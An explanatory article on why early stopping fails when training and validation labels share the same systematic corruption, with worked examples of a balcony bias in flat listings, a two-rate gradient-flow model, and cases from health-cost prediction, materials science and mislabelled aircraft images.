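# Why early stopping fails when training and validation labels share the same systematic corruption

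## What does early stopping need from a validation set?

Early stopping is a method for deciding when to stop training a machine-learning model. As the model fits the examples it is trained on more closely, its predictions on other examples can eventually get worse, which is called overfitting. To limit overfitting, early stopping measures the model's error on a validation set of labeled examples kept out of training and returns the version of the model with the lowest error. The method therefore depends on the validation labels. In many datasets, those labels come from the same annotators, web scrape or measuring instrument as the training labels and contain the same kinds of mistake.

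### The procedure

A model of this kind is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into a prediction. Each training example pairs an input with a label, which is the category (in classification) or number (in regression) that the model should predict. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the small change to the parameters that would reduce the loss fastest and applies it. One pass through the training examples is called an epoch. A large neural network has enough parameters that, after enough training, it can reproduce nearly every training label, including the wrong ones.

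Before training begins, the practitioner sets part of the data aside as a validation set, which gradient descent never uses. After each epoch the practitioner saves the model as it then stands (a checkpoint) and measures its error on the validation set. In classification that error is usually the share of wrong predictions, and in regression the mean squared difference between prediction and label. Validation error rarely falls smoothly, so stopping at the first rise would be hasty. The common remedy is a patience rule: training ends only after a set number of epochs in a row without a new best score, and the practitioner then goes back to the best checkpoint. An invented run with a patience of three looks like this:

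| Epoch | Training error | Validation error | Epochs since the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32% | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | 25% | 0 |
| 3 | 17% | 26% | 1 |
| 4 | 13% | 20% | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | 18% | 0 |
| 6 | 8% | 19% | 1 |
| 7 | 6% | 19% | 2 |
| 8 | 4% | 21% | 3 (stop) |

The rule returns the checkpoint from epoch 5. With a patience of one, training would have stopped at epoch 3 and returned the checkpoint from epoch 2, which has an error of 25%. Training error falls throughout, so it doesn't show when validation error starts to rise.

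Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, trained classifiers on mislabelled data for up to 100 to 150 epochs with a patience of ten. They warn that a short patience can stop training too soon when only about 5% of the labels are wrong, because accuracy on correct labels may peak, fall, and then rise to a second, higher peak. Their theory assumes a patience long enough for the rule to pick any checkpoint in the run. Early stopping then means choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation error, which is the easiest form to reason about.

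### Clean labels, noisy labels and kinds of noise

An example's clean label is its correct target, and its noisy label is the target recorded in the dataset, which may be wrong. On examples not used in training, a checkpoint's clean error is measured against the clean labels and its noisy error against the noisy ones. These two errors can differ greatly. Toner and Storkey give the example of eight images that a web scrape labelled as chihuahuas, four of which show muffins. A classifier that tells the dogs from the muffins perfectly has a clean error of zero and a noisy error of 50%.

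The best stopping point is the checkpoint with the lowest clean error, and identifying it requires clean labels. Clean early stopping chooses the checkpoint using a clean validation set. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, assuming that a small clean set was available. Noisy early stopping uses a validation set whose labels are corrupted like the training labels, which is often all a practitioner has.

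Researchers sort label noise in classification by what the mistakes depend on.

- **Uniform symmetric noise** strikes every example at the same rate, and every wrong class is equally likely. With ten classes and a noise rate of 36%, each of the nine wrong classes receives 4% of the labels.
- **Asymmetric noise** favours some confusions over others. In its pairwise form, the mislabelled members of a class all go to one particular other class, as when annotators call some wolves dogs. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, used a version for handwritten digits in which the wrong label is always the next digit, so that a 3 becomes a 4.
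- **Instance-dependent noise** varies with the input itself and not only with its class. Annotators might mislabel wolves mainly when the photograph shows a collar or a garden fence.

Systematic corruption is label error that is predictable from the input and recurs on new examples labelled in the same way. Suppose a model is trained to estimate the living area of flats from their floor plans, and the estate agent who supplied the figures always counts the balcony as living space. Every flat with a balcony then has an inflated label in the training set, the validation set and next year's listings. For regression, the bias function b(x) is the average amount by which the recorded target exceeds the true one at input x. Here b(x) is the area of the balcony, or zero for flats without one.

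Unpredictable noise has no such connection to the input. If the agent measures carelessly, one flat comes out slightly too large and the next slightly too small, and nothing in either floor plan indicates which. A model can reproduce these errors only by memorising the wrong labels of particular training examples, which does not generalise to new ones.

Classification noise often combines unpredictable errors with regular ones. If pairwise noise labels 40% of wolf photographs "dog", nobody can predict which photographs will be mislabelled, but the 40% rate recurs in every new batch. Instance-dependent noise can contain much richer regularities, and Baygorrea and Gomes caution that a network may learn patterns in such noise as well as memorising individual labels.

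### Why people stop early on noisy data

Networks trained on partly wrong labels often learn the patterns that many examples share before they memorise individual mistakes. In between, the model's predictions are more accurate than its training labels, and early stopping is meant to end training during that period.

Baygorrea and Gomes measured the sequence on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a small network and uniform symmetric noise. They trained for 200 epochs, ten times at each noise rate, and obtained these averages:

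| Wrong labels in training | Lowest clean error | Epoch of lowest clean error | Epoch when half the wrong labels were memorised | Clean error after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 14.5% |
| 40% | 3.5% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 34.1% |
| 60% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 57.0% |
| 80% | 13.7% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 80.0% |

At epoch 5, with 40% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the correct digit for about 96% of the mislabelled training images. By epoch 200, it had memorised 98% of the wrong labels, and its clean error had risen almost tenfold.

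The proportions of the labels may explain this. In that dataset, 60% of the images of a 7 are labelled 7, and between 4% and 5% are labelled as each of the other digits. Early steps of gradient descent change the prediction for all the sevens together, and their net effect is to move it towards 7. To learn that one 7 is labelled as a 2, the network has to separate that image from hundreds of nearly identical images, which takes longer.

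*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) gives an early proof of this intuition. It splits the gap between the predictions and the recorded labels into the gap to the correct labels and the corruption itself. Small changes to the parameters shift some combinations of predictions a lot and others hardly at all. When the inputs form tight clusters, the combinations that shift easily are broadly those that move a whole cluster together. The gap to the correct labels lies along these combinations, so gradient descent closes it within a few steps. The corruption makes labels differ within a cluster and lies along the combinations that barely move, so fitting it takes many more steps.

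The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and requires every cluster to have a single correct label. It also caps the share of wrong labels in each cluster, at a quarter for two classes coded as −1 and 1. An annotator who mislabels one whole cluster breaks that condition, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the network learns the correct label there.

Li and colleagues' result also describes networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values, so it leaves out much of what happens when a network learns new features of its inputs. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, on artificial inputs made of two patches. One patch carries a signal that identifies the true class, and the other holds random values unrelated to the class. Each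 training label has a fixed probability, below one half, of being flipped.

In the first stage the network learns mainly the signal, and by the end it assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. The correctly labelled examples then contribute little to the gradient, because the network already fits them, and the mislabelled ones contribute more. In the second stage the network fits a constant fraction of the mislabelled examples by using their random patches. Its clean error is then at least half the smaller of the two flipping rates, on test inputs that reuse the training set's random patches with some fresh variation. A network stopped at the end of the first stage has a clean error close to zero when the inputs have enough dimensions relative to the number of examples. Han and colleagues saw the same two stages in a standard image network trained to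 tell aeroplanes from cars with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples, scored against their wrong labels, first dropped and later rose to 100%.

All this applies to mistakes scattered at random, which Han and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their theory. The separation becomes less clear as the mistakes agree more with one another. Song and colleagues found that a network took up wrong labels sooner under pairwise noise than under symmetric noise. Some of that early uptake is probably not memorisation. After one epoch with 40% pairwise noise, the network of Baygorrea and Gomes gave the recorded wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled digits. A network that ignored which individual images were mislabelled would be expected to do so for 19%. Their network had begun to label some members of a class as the next digit, whether or not those images were mislabelled,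 so a network can learn patterned errors first.

Even when label noise is random, networks do not always fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on addition modulo 113, using the whole training set for each step of gradient descent. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones, and a similar order appeared on MNIST with the same training method.

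The other result concerns the damage done late in training. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs while a fifth of the training images were cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at cats and dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger and deeper networks reached their lowest clean error after they had fitted every car label, and that error barely rose afterwards. For networks like these, early stopping may bring no gain on random noise. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová place the analysis by Han and colleagues among results for shallow networks, which do not explain this behaviour.

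### Level and order

When the best stopping point comes early, practitioners still have to find it. Han and colleagues concede that nobody can compute the end of the first stage for a real dataset, and propose validation accuracy as a practical substitute. With noisy validation labels, this works only if error on the noisy labels is lowest at the same point in training as error on clean labels.

Early stopping needs validation error to rank checkpoints in the same order as clean error, but the two errors need not be close in size. With ten classes and 36% uniform symmetric noise, a correct prediction disagrees with the recorded label 36% of the time. A wrong prediction disagrees with it 96% of the time, since it matches the recorded label by chance in the remaining 4%. A checkpoint with a clean error of 5% therefore has a noisy error of 39% (0.95 × 36% + 0.05 × 96%), and one with a clean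 error of 10% has a noisy error of 42%. Both noisy errors are far too high, but the better checkpoint still has the lower one. The noise shrinks the gap between the two checkpoints from five percentage points to three, so a small validation set is more likely to rank them in the wrong order by chance. Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST with exactly this noise, and its clean and noisy accuracies across epochs fell almost perfectly on the line that the calculation predicts.

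If every validation error in the invented run were 30 percentage points higher, training would still stop after epoch 8 and return epoch 5. If only epoch 8's error were four points lower, its score of 17% would be the new best, so training would continue and epoch 5 could no longer be returned. Errors in the validation scores can therefore change which checkpoint is chosen only if they favour some checkpoints over others.

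Systematic corruption can make a worse checkpoint score better on the validation set. If an agent's listings count the balcony as living area, a checkpoint that has learned to add the balcony matches the listings better than one that has not, but estimates the true living area worse. Toner and Storkey study only classification, but they give a similar regression example of where early stopping is likely to fail, in which someone adds a small positive amount to the targets in both the training and validation sets.

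Let R(t) be the clean error of the checkpoint saved after epoch t, and R̃(t) its noisy error. Noisy early stopping finds the best stopping point if the t that minimises R̃ also minimises R. This is guaranteed when R̃(s) < R̃(t) for every pair of checkpoints with R(s) < R(t), even if R̃ is far from R. Validation scores can therefore be inaccurate as long as they rank the checkpoints correctly, at least at the top of the ranking.

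## Why can't a validation set with the same bias reveal the problem?

Toner and Storkey give a regression example in which the corruption adds a value between 0 and 1 to every target in both the training and validation sets. They call the example "purely illustrative" and did not test it, but a short calculation confirms that early stopping fails in this case.

Suppose that every added value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that error means the average squared difference. A perfect model predicts each true target exactly, so it misses each recorded target by the added value, and its noisy error is the average square of that value, 1/3. A model that always predicts the true target plus 1/2 has a clean error of 1/4. However, it misses the recorded targets by at most 1/2 in either direction, and its noisy error is only 1/12. Its validation error is therefore a quarter of the perfect model's.

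More generally, a model that adds c to every true target has a clean error of c² and a noisy error of c² − c + 1/3:

| Amount added to every true target (c) | Clean error | Noisy error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 |

If a model's predictions drifted from c = 0 to c = 0.5 during training, the validation error would fall at every epoch and the patience rule would never end the run. The validation error would start to rise only after c passed 0.5, and at c = 1, where every prediction is wrong by 1, it would be the same as for a perfect model.

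The added value has the same average, 1/2, for every example, so a model can learn that average. The rest varies between −1/2 and 1/2, can't be predicted from the input, and accounts for the 1/12 that no model can remove.

### The terms of the noisy error

The same split works when the bias differs from one input to the next. Let the recorded target at input x be f(x) + b(x) + e, where f(x) is the true target and b(x) is the bias function. The remainder e is unpredictable noise, which averages zero at every input and has variance σ². Let h(x) be a checkpoint's prediction, and let E[ ] stand for the average over new examples. The noisy error is then

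R̃ = E[(h − f − b − e)²] = E[(h − f − b)²] + σ².

Multiplying out the square also produces the term −2E[(h − f − b)e], which vanishes on held-out examples because h was trained without them and so doesn't depend on their values of e. The formula shows that the noisy error measures the distance from h to f + b, but the practitioner wants the distance from h to f. Only a model that reproduces the whole bias achieves the lowest possible noisy error, σ², and that model's clean error is E[b²].

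Expanding the remaining square separates out the clean error, R = E[(h − f)²]:

R̃ = R − 2E[(h − f)b] + E[b²] + σ².

The last two terms are the same for every checkpoint, so they don't change the order of the scores. The middle term multiplies the model's error at each input by the bias there and averages the result. If the model overshoots where the labels overshoot, the product is positive and the validation score improves. If the model's errors are unrelated to the bias, the term is zero.

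Even a slight lean towards the bias pays off. A model that is perfect except that it adds a tenth of the bias has a clean error of only 0.01 × E[b²], but its noisy error is lower than the perfect model's by 0.19 × E[b²]. For two checkpoints s and t, where s has the higher clean error, s still gets the better validation score whenever

2E[(h_s − h_t)b] > R(s) − R(t).

The estate agent who counts balconies as living area provides a concrete case. Suppose half the flats have a balcony of 10 m², so that b is 10 for those flats and 0 for the others, and E[b²] is 50. Careless measurement adds unpredictable noise with a variance of 9. The table compares four invented checkpoints, saved in the order A to D, whose other errors average zero and have nothing to do with balconies:

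| Checkpoint | Share of the balcony added | Mean square of other errors | Clean error | 2E[(h − f)b] | Noisy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 16 | 16 | 0 | 75 |
| B | half | 9 | 21.5 | 50 | 30.5 |
| C | all | 4 | 54 | 100 | 13 |
| D | all | 12 | 62 | 100 | 21 |

Noisy early stopping returns C, although A is the best stopping point and has the worst validation score of the four. C's root-mean-square error against the true living area is about 7.3 m², compared with 4 m² for A. C is more accurate than A on everything except the balconies, where its error matches the bias in the validation labels and so improves its score. Real runs may not follow this pattern as clearly, because when the bias appears depends on how fast the network learns it.

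The root-mean-square clean error of the chosen checkpoint exceeds that of the best stopping point by at most twice the root-mean-square size of the bias. This is because the chosen checkpoint is at least as close to f + b as the best stopping point is, and f + b differs from f by the size of the bias. The first example reaches this limit when c = 1, because the bias is then 1/2 and a model that is wrong by 1 ties with a perfect one. A small bias can therefore do only limited harm, but we can't infer its size from the validation score.

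In linear regression, least squares fitted to the recorded targets gives the coefficients for the true targets plus the coefficients from regressing the label error on the same inputs. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) gives a formula of this kind for training on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest. The formula depends on a regression with the measurement error as the outcome. Any part of that error that the inputs can predict systematically distorts the model's predictions.

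### What such a validation set still detects

If b is zero everywhere, the noisy error is the clean error plus σ², and a large enough validation set ranks the checkpoints correctly however noisy the measurements are. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) suggests that label bias has received less attention than other measurement problems because researchers often assume errors are of this harmless kind. This is a strong assumption. For yes-or-no labels, *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) finds that training on error-prone labels gives unbiased predictions only if the two kinds of mistake are equally likely at every input. In regression, overestimates and underestimates have to cancel at every input. If an agent overstates flats with balconies by 10 m² and understates an equal number of other flats by 10 m², the average error is zero,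 but the labels are still biased.

Even with a bias present, validation error shows when a model is memorising unpredictable noise. Gradient descent moves the predictions towards the particular values of e in the training examples, so the term −2E[(h − f − b)e] does not vanish there and lowers the training error. The held-out examples have independent values of e, so memorisation does not help on them and adds to the error. Selecting by validation error therefore correctly favours C over D in the table, where D's other errors have grown from 4 to 12.

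Validation can reveal that a model has memorised careless errors without revealing the bias from the balconies. Consider a model that copies the recorded area of the most similar flat in the training set. Its training error is zero, since every training flat is its own closest match. With enough flats, the closest match to a new flat has almost the same true area and the same balcony, but a different careless error. The model's noisy error is therefore the variance of the difference between two independent careless errors, which is 9 + 9 = 18. A model that predicts f + b exactly has a noisy error of 9, so the memorisation adds 9. It also adds 9 to the clean error, which is 59 for the copying model and 50 for the other. The balconies account for 50 of each model's clean error but add nothing to either noisy error.

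Validation protects against memorised errors only if the errors in the training and validation sets are independent. If an estate agent lists the same flat twice and one copy lands in each set, both copies contain the same measurement error, and a model that memorised the error in training gets a better validation score for reproducing it.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A larger validation set gives a more precise estimate of the error against the corrupted labels, not against the true ones. In the example of values added between 0 and 1, the perfect model beats the model that is wrong by 1/2 only if the added values in the validation set average less than 1/4. The probability of that falls from one in four with a single validation example to one in 24 with four and about one in 400 with ten, so a larger set makes the wrong choice more likely. *Sources of Uncertainty in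 Supervised Machine Learning* likewise notes that a larger sample cannot reduce the bias from a mismeasured outcome.

Measuring the same examples again does not help either. If the agent measures every flat k times and records the average, the unpredictable variance falls from σ² to σ²/k. But every measurement includes the balcony, so b and the order of the checkpoints' noisy errors stay the same. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure* (Vach and Gerke, 2021) gives a medical example. Doctors use a combined PET and CT scan to measure the active part of a tumour, but inflamed tissue around the tumour looks very similar. Neither the observer nor the machine can tell them apart, so the scan overstates the tumour's size, and a repeat scan by another observer overstates it in the same way. Vach and Gerke conclude that studies based on repeated measurements risk underestimating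 the true error.

Extra training labels can make a model worse while its validation score improves. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) showed this in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, using US census data to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000. About a third of the men in the data do, compared with about a tenth of the women. They treated earnings as a biased proxy for something like the income a person's skills deserve. To simulate the true labels, they changed randomly chosen women from "no" to "yes" until the proportions matched. They then trained a model on the recorded labels and added up to 200 people, one at a time, using a method that partly aims to even out performance between the sexes.

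As the training set grew, the gap in accuracy between men and women narrowed when measured on held-out recorded labels but widened when measured against the simulated true labels. A second measure was the gap between the groups in the share of "yes" cases the model found. By the recorded labels, the best point to stop collecting data was after about 80 additions, but by the simulated true labels, collecting more data had only made the existing gap worse. Although this is a classification task and the measure is a difference between groups, someone who had only the recorded labels might have stopped at about 80 additions, believing the gap had closed when it had grown.

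### Two worlds that produce the same data

A cleverer rule than early stopping might seem able to spot the bias, for instance by examining the residuals or the shape of the learning curve. With only the recorded data to work from, no such rule exists. Consider two possible worlds:

- **The biased world.** The true target is f, and the labels have bias b.
- **The unbiased world.** The true target is f + b, and the labels have no bias.

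Both worlds have the same inputs and the same unpredictable noise e, and the recorded target is f + b + e in each, so any given dataset is as probable in one world as in the other. Training curves and checkpoints are computed from the dataset, so they add no information about which world it came from. Any rule that uses only the dataset leads to the same choice in both worlds or, if it involves chance, to each choice with the same probability.

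The agent's figures for the flats include the balcony, so they are biased if the buyer wants to know the indoor area. If the buyer wants the indoor area plus the balcony, the same figures are correct apart from careless measurement. The floor plans and listings are identical in both cases. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky argue more generally that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because it depends on what the model is supposed to predict.

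Some error is also unavoidable. The two candidate truths, f and f + b, differ by the root-mean-square size of the bias, so any set of predictions must be at least half that far from one of them. For the flats, the bias has size √50, or about 7.1 m², so whichever checkpoint a rule selects, its predictions have a root-mean-square error of at least 3.5 m² in one of the two worlds. A model that adds half of every balcony's area and makes no other errors reaches this minimum in both worlds. Noisy early stopping works well in the unbiased world, and a practitioner who relies on it is in effect assuming that b is zero.

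Telling the two worlds apart requires information from outside the dataset, such as clean labels. If a surveyor measures the indoor area of some of the flats, the recorded areas will turn out to be 10 m² too high on average for flats with balconies, with no average excess for the others. *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) explains that in medical statistics, investigators who have true values for some people can examine the form of the error directly, while those who have only repeated measurements must assume a form. The clean labels must include flats with balconies, because flats without them have the same true area in both worlds.

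The other source is an assumption about b. Katsuki and Osogami (2023), in *Regression with Sensor Data Containing Incomplete Observations*, consider sensors that sometimes register only part of what they should measure. A low reading may then mean a weak signal or an incomplete observation, and nothing in the data marks which readings are incomplete. We can still infer from how the sensor works that the bias is downwards, which rules out labels that are systematically too high but leaves the size of the bias unknown.

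*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) separates uncertainty about which model of the measurement error is reasonable from uncertainty about the values of its parameters. Existing methods can estimate the parameters from data, but they need assumptions about how the recorded outcome relates to the true one. If those assumptions are wrong, a larger dataset makes the estimates more precise without removing their bias.

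### When the bias does no harm

Some uses of a model need only the order of its predictions. A buyer who wants to visit the ten largest flats can still find them if every listing is 5 m² too high, because a constant b leaves the order of f unchanged. The same is true of any bias that preserves the order of the true values, such as a 10% inflation of every area. The balcony bias does change the order, since it puts a 60 m² flat with a 10 m² balcony ahead of a 65 m² flat without one.

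With a constant bias, the choice of validation score still matters. Squared error is lower when a checkpoint's predictions include the constant, so the checkpoint with the lowest error may be one that has learned the constant but ranks the flats less well. Practitioners can avoid this by subtracting the average difference between predictions and labels before squaring, which removes the constant. The noisy score then equals the corresponding clean score plus σ², so it ranks the checkpoints correctly.

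If the values themselves matter, a constant bias is at least easy to remove once somebody has measured it. Vach and Gerke regard the spread of a measurement error as more serious than its average because users can subtract a known average from every measurement. In the balcony example, subtracting 5 m² from every label would reduce the average error to zero but leave half the labels 5 m² too high and the other half 5 m² too low.

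### Health costs in place of medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents a case in which the usual checks failed to catch biased numerical targets. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra care. The widely used product in this study took a year of a patient's insurance claims and predicted their medical costs for the following year. It was meant to identify need, and cost served as the label. This was a reasonable choice, which other developers also made, because sicker patients generally cost more.

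The researchers examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software performed well for both groups when judged by cost. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The hospital's records also contained diagnoses and laboratory results, so the researchers could compare the scores with patients' actual health. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attribute the difference to unequal access to care and to how Black patients fare within the health system. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to receive the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White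 patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The programme automatically enrolled patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile, so enrolment depended on rank. Costs understated need by different amounts in different groups, which changed the ranking. If the shortfall had been the same for everyone, the same people would have qualified. The software was biased even though race was not an input. A model can learn any part of the shortfall that is predictable from its inputs, and the kinds of care patients had used also differed by race.

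An experiment in the same study shows how the validation label determines which model looks best. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on two thirds of their data, each with a different label, and tested them on the remaining third. For each predictor, they took the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk and calculated what share of each outcome this group accounted for:

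| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three predictors ranks first on the outcome it was trained to predict. A developer who chose among them by held-out total costs would pick the one whose high-risk group has the fewest chronic conditions. Choosing among finished models in this way poses the same selection problem as choosing among checkpoints from one run. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, and Obermeyer and colleagues stress that no single precise measure of health exists.

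The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal risk scores, the Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the software's inputs and training process the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

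### A case with early stopping

In materials science, researchers have used early stopping when training networks on biased targets. The target is a compound's formation energy, which helps predict whether the compound is stable. Laboratory measurements are scarce, so most models learn from values computed with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method based on quantum mechanics. In *Enhancing materials property prediction by leveraging computational and experimental data*, Jha, Choudhary and colleagues (2019) trained a network on computed values from a database of about 341,000 compounds. They held out a tenth of the data for validation and stopped training when the validation error had not improved for 200 training steps.

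The network's average absolute error was 0.042 electronvolts per atom on the held-out computed values and 0.135 on laboratory measurements. The second figure is approximate because Jha, Choudhary and colleagues (2020) reported in *Author Correction* that duplicates among the measurements slightly affected the results.

*Moving closer to experimental level materials property prediction using AI* (Jha, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap for a network that also used each compound's crystal structure. Its error was again 0.042 on held-out computed values, but 0.120 on measurements of 137 compounds. The researchers attribute the larger error to discrepancies that the network learned from the computed labels. For the 125 of those compounds whose labels they could check, the labels differed from the measurements by 0.078 on average.

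The labels may not account for the whole gap. If the network had matched the computed values as closely on the measured compounds as elsewhere, its error against the measurements could have been at most about 0.042 + 0.078 = 0.120, and that only if the two errors had the same sign for nearly every compound. The network therefore probably also predicted the computed values less accurately for these compounds than for the rest of the database.

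The errors in the computed values are at least partly systematic. *Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs* (2026) trained a model to predict these errors from the compound. Even on the least favourable test split (277 compounds), the model's corrections brought the computed energies closer to the measurements. If a model can predict an error for new compounds, a network trained on the computed values can learn that error too.

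*CrysXPP* (2021) reports that computed formation energies for 1,500 crystals differed from measured ones by an average of 0.21, and that a network trained on computed values had about the same average error. Further training on a small number of laboratory measurements helped more than further training on the same number of computed values.

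## Would stopping earlier have helped?

When noisy early stopping returns a poor checkpoint, the run may have contained a better one with a worse validation score, or no better one at all. In the invented run on flats, noisy early stopping returned checkpoint C, but stopping earlier, at checkpoint A, would have given less than a third of C's clean error. If the network had learned to add the balconies before it learned to read the rest of the floor plan, the run would have had no checkpoint like A, and using clean validation labels could not have produced one.

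The clean error of the chosen checkpoint splits along the same line:

R(chosen) = R(best) + [R(chosen) − R(best)].

The difference in brackets is the extra error from choosing a bad stopping point, which a large enough clean validation set removes. R(best) is the lowest clean error in the run, and no stopping rule can get below it. The size of each term depends mostly on whether the model learns the true pattern or the corruption first.

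### Learning the truth and the bias at different speeds

Suppose the input is two unrelated quantities, u and v, each with mean zero and variance one. The true target is u, but the recorded target is u + 0.5v, so the signal has size 1 and the bias has size 0.5. The example omits unpredictable noise because it would add the same σ² to every noisy error. The model predicts pu + qv and starts from p = q = 0. A perfect model has p = 1 and q = 0, but training on the recorded targets moves q towards 0.5.

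Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each coefficient closes its remaining gap at a constant proportional rate. With rate r for the signal and rate s for the bias,

p(t) = 1 − e^(−rt) and q(t) = 0.5(1 − e^(−st)).

The rates depend on how each quantity is scaled in the input. If the scaling gives u ten times the variance of v, p's gap shrinks ten times as fast as q's.

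Because u and v are unrelated, the squared errors in the two coefficients simply add up:

- **Clean error:** (1 − p)² + q² = e^(−2rt) + 0.25(1 − e^(−st))²
- **Noisy error:** (1 − p)² + (0.5 − q)² = e^(−2rt) + 0.25e^(−2st)

Both terms of the noisy error shrink for as long as training lasts, whatever the rates. Noisy early stopping therefore always runs to the end, where the clean error approaches 0.5² = 0.25. The table compares a run that learns the signal ten times as fast as the bias (r = 1, s = 0.1) with one that has the rates exchanged (r = 0.1, s = 1):

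| Time t | Signal faster: clean error | Signal faster: noisy error | Bias faster: clean error | Bias faster: noisy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.250 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.340 | 0.919 | 0.853 |
| 2.7 | 0.019 | 0.150 | 0.800 | 0.584 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.092 | 0.615 | 0.368 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.135 |
| 20 | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.268 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 0.247 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.000 |

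When the model learns the signal faster than the bias, the best stopping point is near t = 2.7, where the clean error is about 0.0185. By then the model has learned 93% of the signal and 24% of the bias. The error on the noisy validation labels keeps falling after that point, so early stopping based on those labels ends with a clean error more than 13 times as high. Clean validation labels would have prevented nearly all of this increase.

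With the rates swapped, the model has learned 93% of the bias and 24% of the signal by t = 2.7. Its clean error falls toward 0.25 throughout training, so the last checkpoint is the best one. Early stopping on noisy validation labels selects that checkpoint, as it would with clean labels, but the model is still as biased as in the other run.

The dividing line between the two outcomes follows from subtracting 0.25 from the clean error, which leaves

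e^(−2rt) − 0.5e^(−st) + 0.25e^(−2st).

If s is at least 2r, then e^(−st) is never larger than e^(−2rt), so the expression stays positive and no stopping time beats 0.25. If s is smaller than 2r, the negative term outlasts the other two and the expression eventually drops below zero, so some earlier checkpoint is better than the last one. It may be only slightly better:

| Speed of learning the bias relative to the signal (s/r) | Lowest clean error at any time |
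|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.200 |
| 1.5 | 0.244 |
| 2 or more | 0.250 |

At equal speeds, perfect stopping removes only a fifth of the final error.

The example assumes that the bias is unrelated to the true target. If the labels instead inflate every value by half, the recorded target is 1.5u, and the bias again has size 0.5. The coefficient p now climbs from 0 towards 1.5. It passes 1 at t ≈ 1.1/r, where the clean error is zero, however fast the model learns. Noisy early stopping continues training past this point and again finishes with a clean error of 0.25. So a good stopping point can exist even when the model learns signal and bias together, provided that the model passes through the correct solution on its way to the biased one.

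### Aircraft on the ground

The two-rate example sets the speeds by hand. To see which speeds occur in practice, researchers have added labelling errors to image datasets and tracked when networks learned them. In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) started from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They sorted the aircraft into flying and landed, then relabelled every landed aircraft as an automobile. This made 2.7% of all labels wrong, or about 27% of the aircraft labels.

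They then trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, for 100 epochs. After each epoch they counted how many mislabelled images the network assigned to their wrong recorded class. With symmetric noise, the network fitted the correct labels well before the wrong ones, so early stopping could separate the two. With the landed aircraft, it fitted the wrong labels early in training, so there was no such gap.

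Bai and colleagues attribute this to the gradient. Landed aircraft resemble one another and all carry the same wrong label, so the gradient pushes predictions for the whole group towards "automobile" early in training. Bai and colleagues call the result memorisation, but the network would probably also classify landed aircraft it has never seen as automobiles, and those predictions would count as correct on a validation set with the same corrupted labels.

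The effect is produced by "subclass-dominant noise", in which the most common label for a subclass is wrong. A subclass is a group within a class that has a distinctive look. The paper's example is the Sphynx, a cat without whiskers, which an inexperienced annotator might usually label as a dog.

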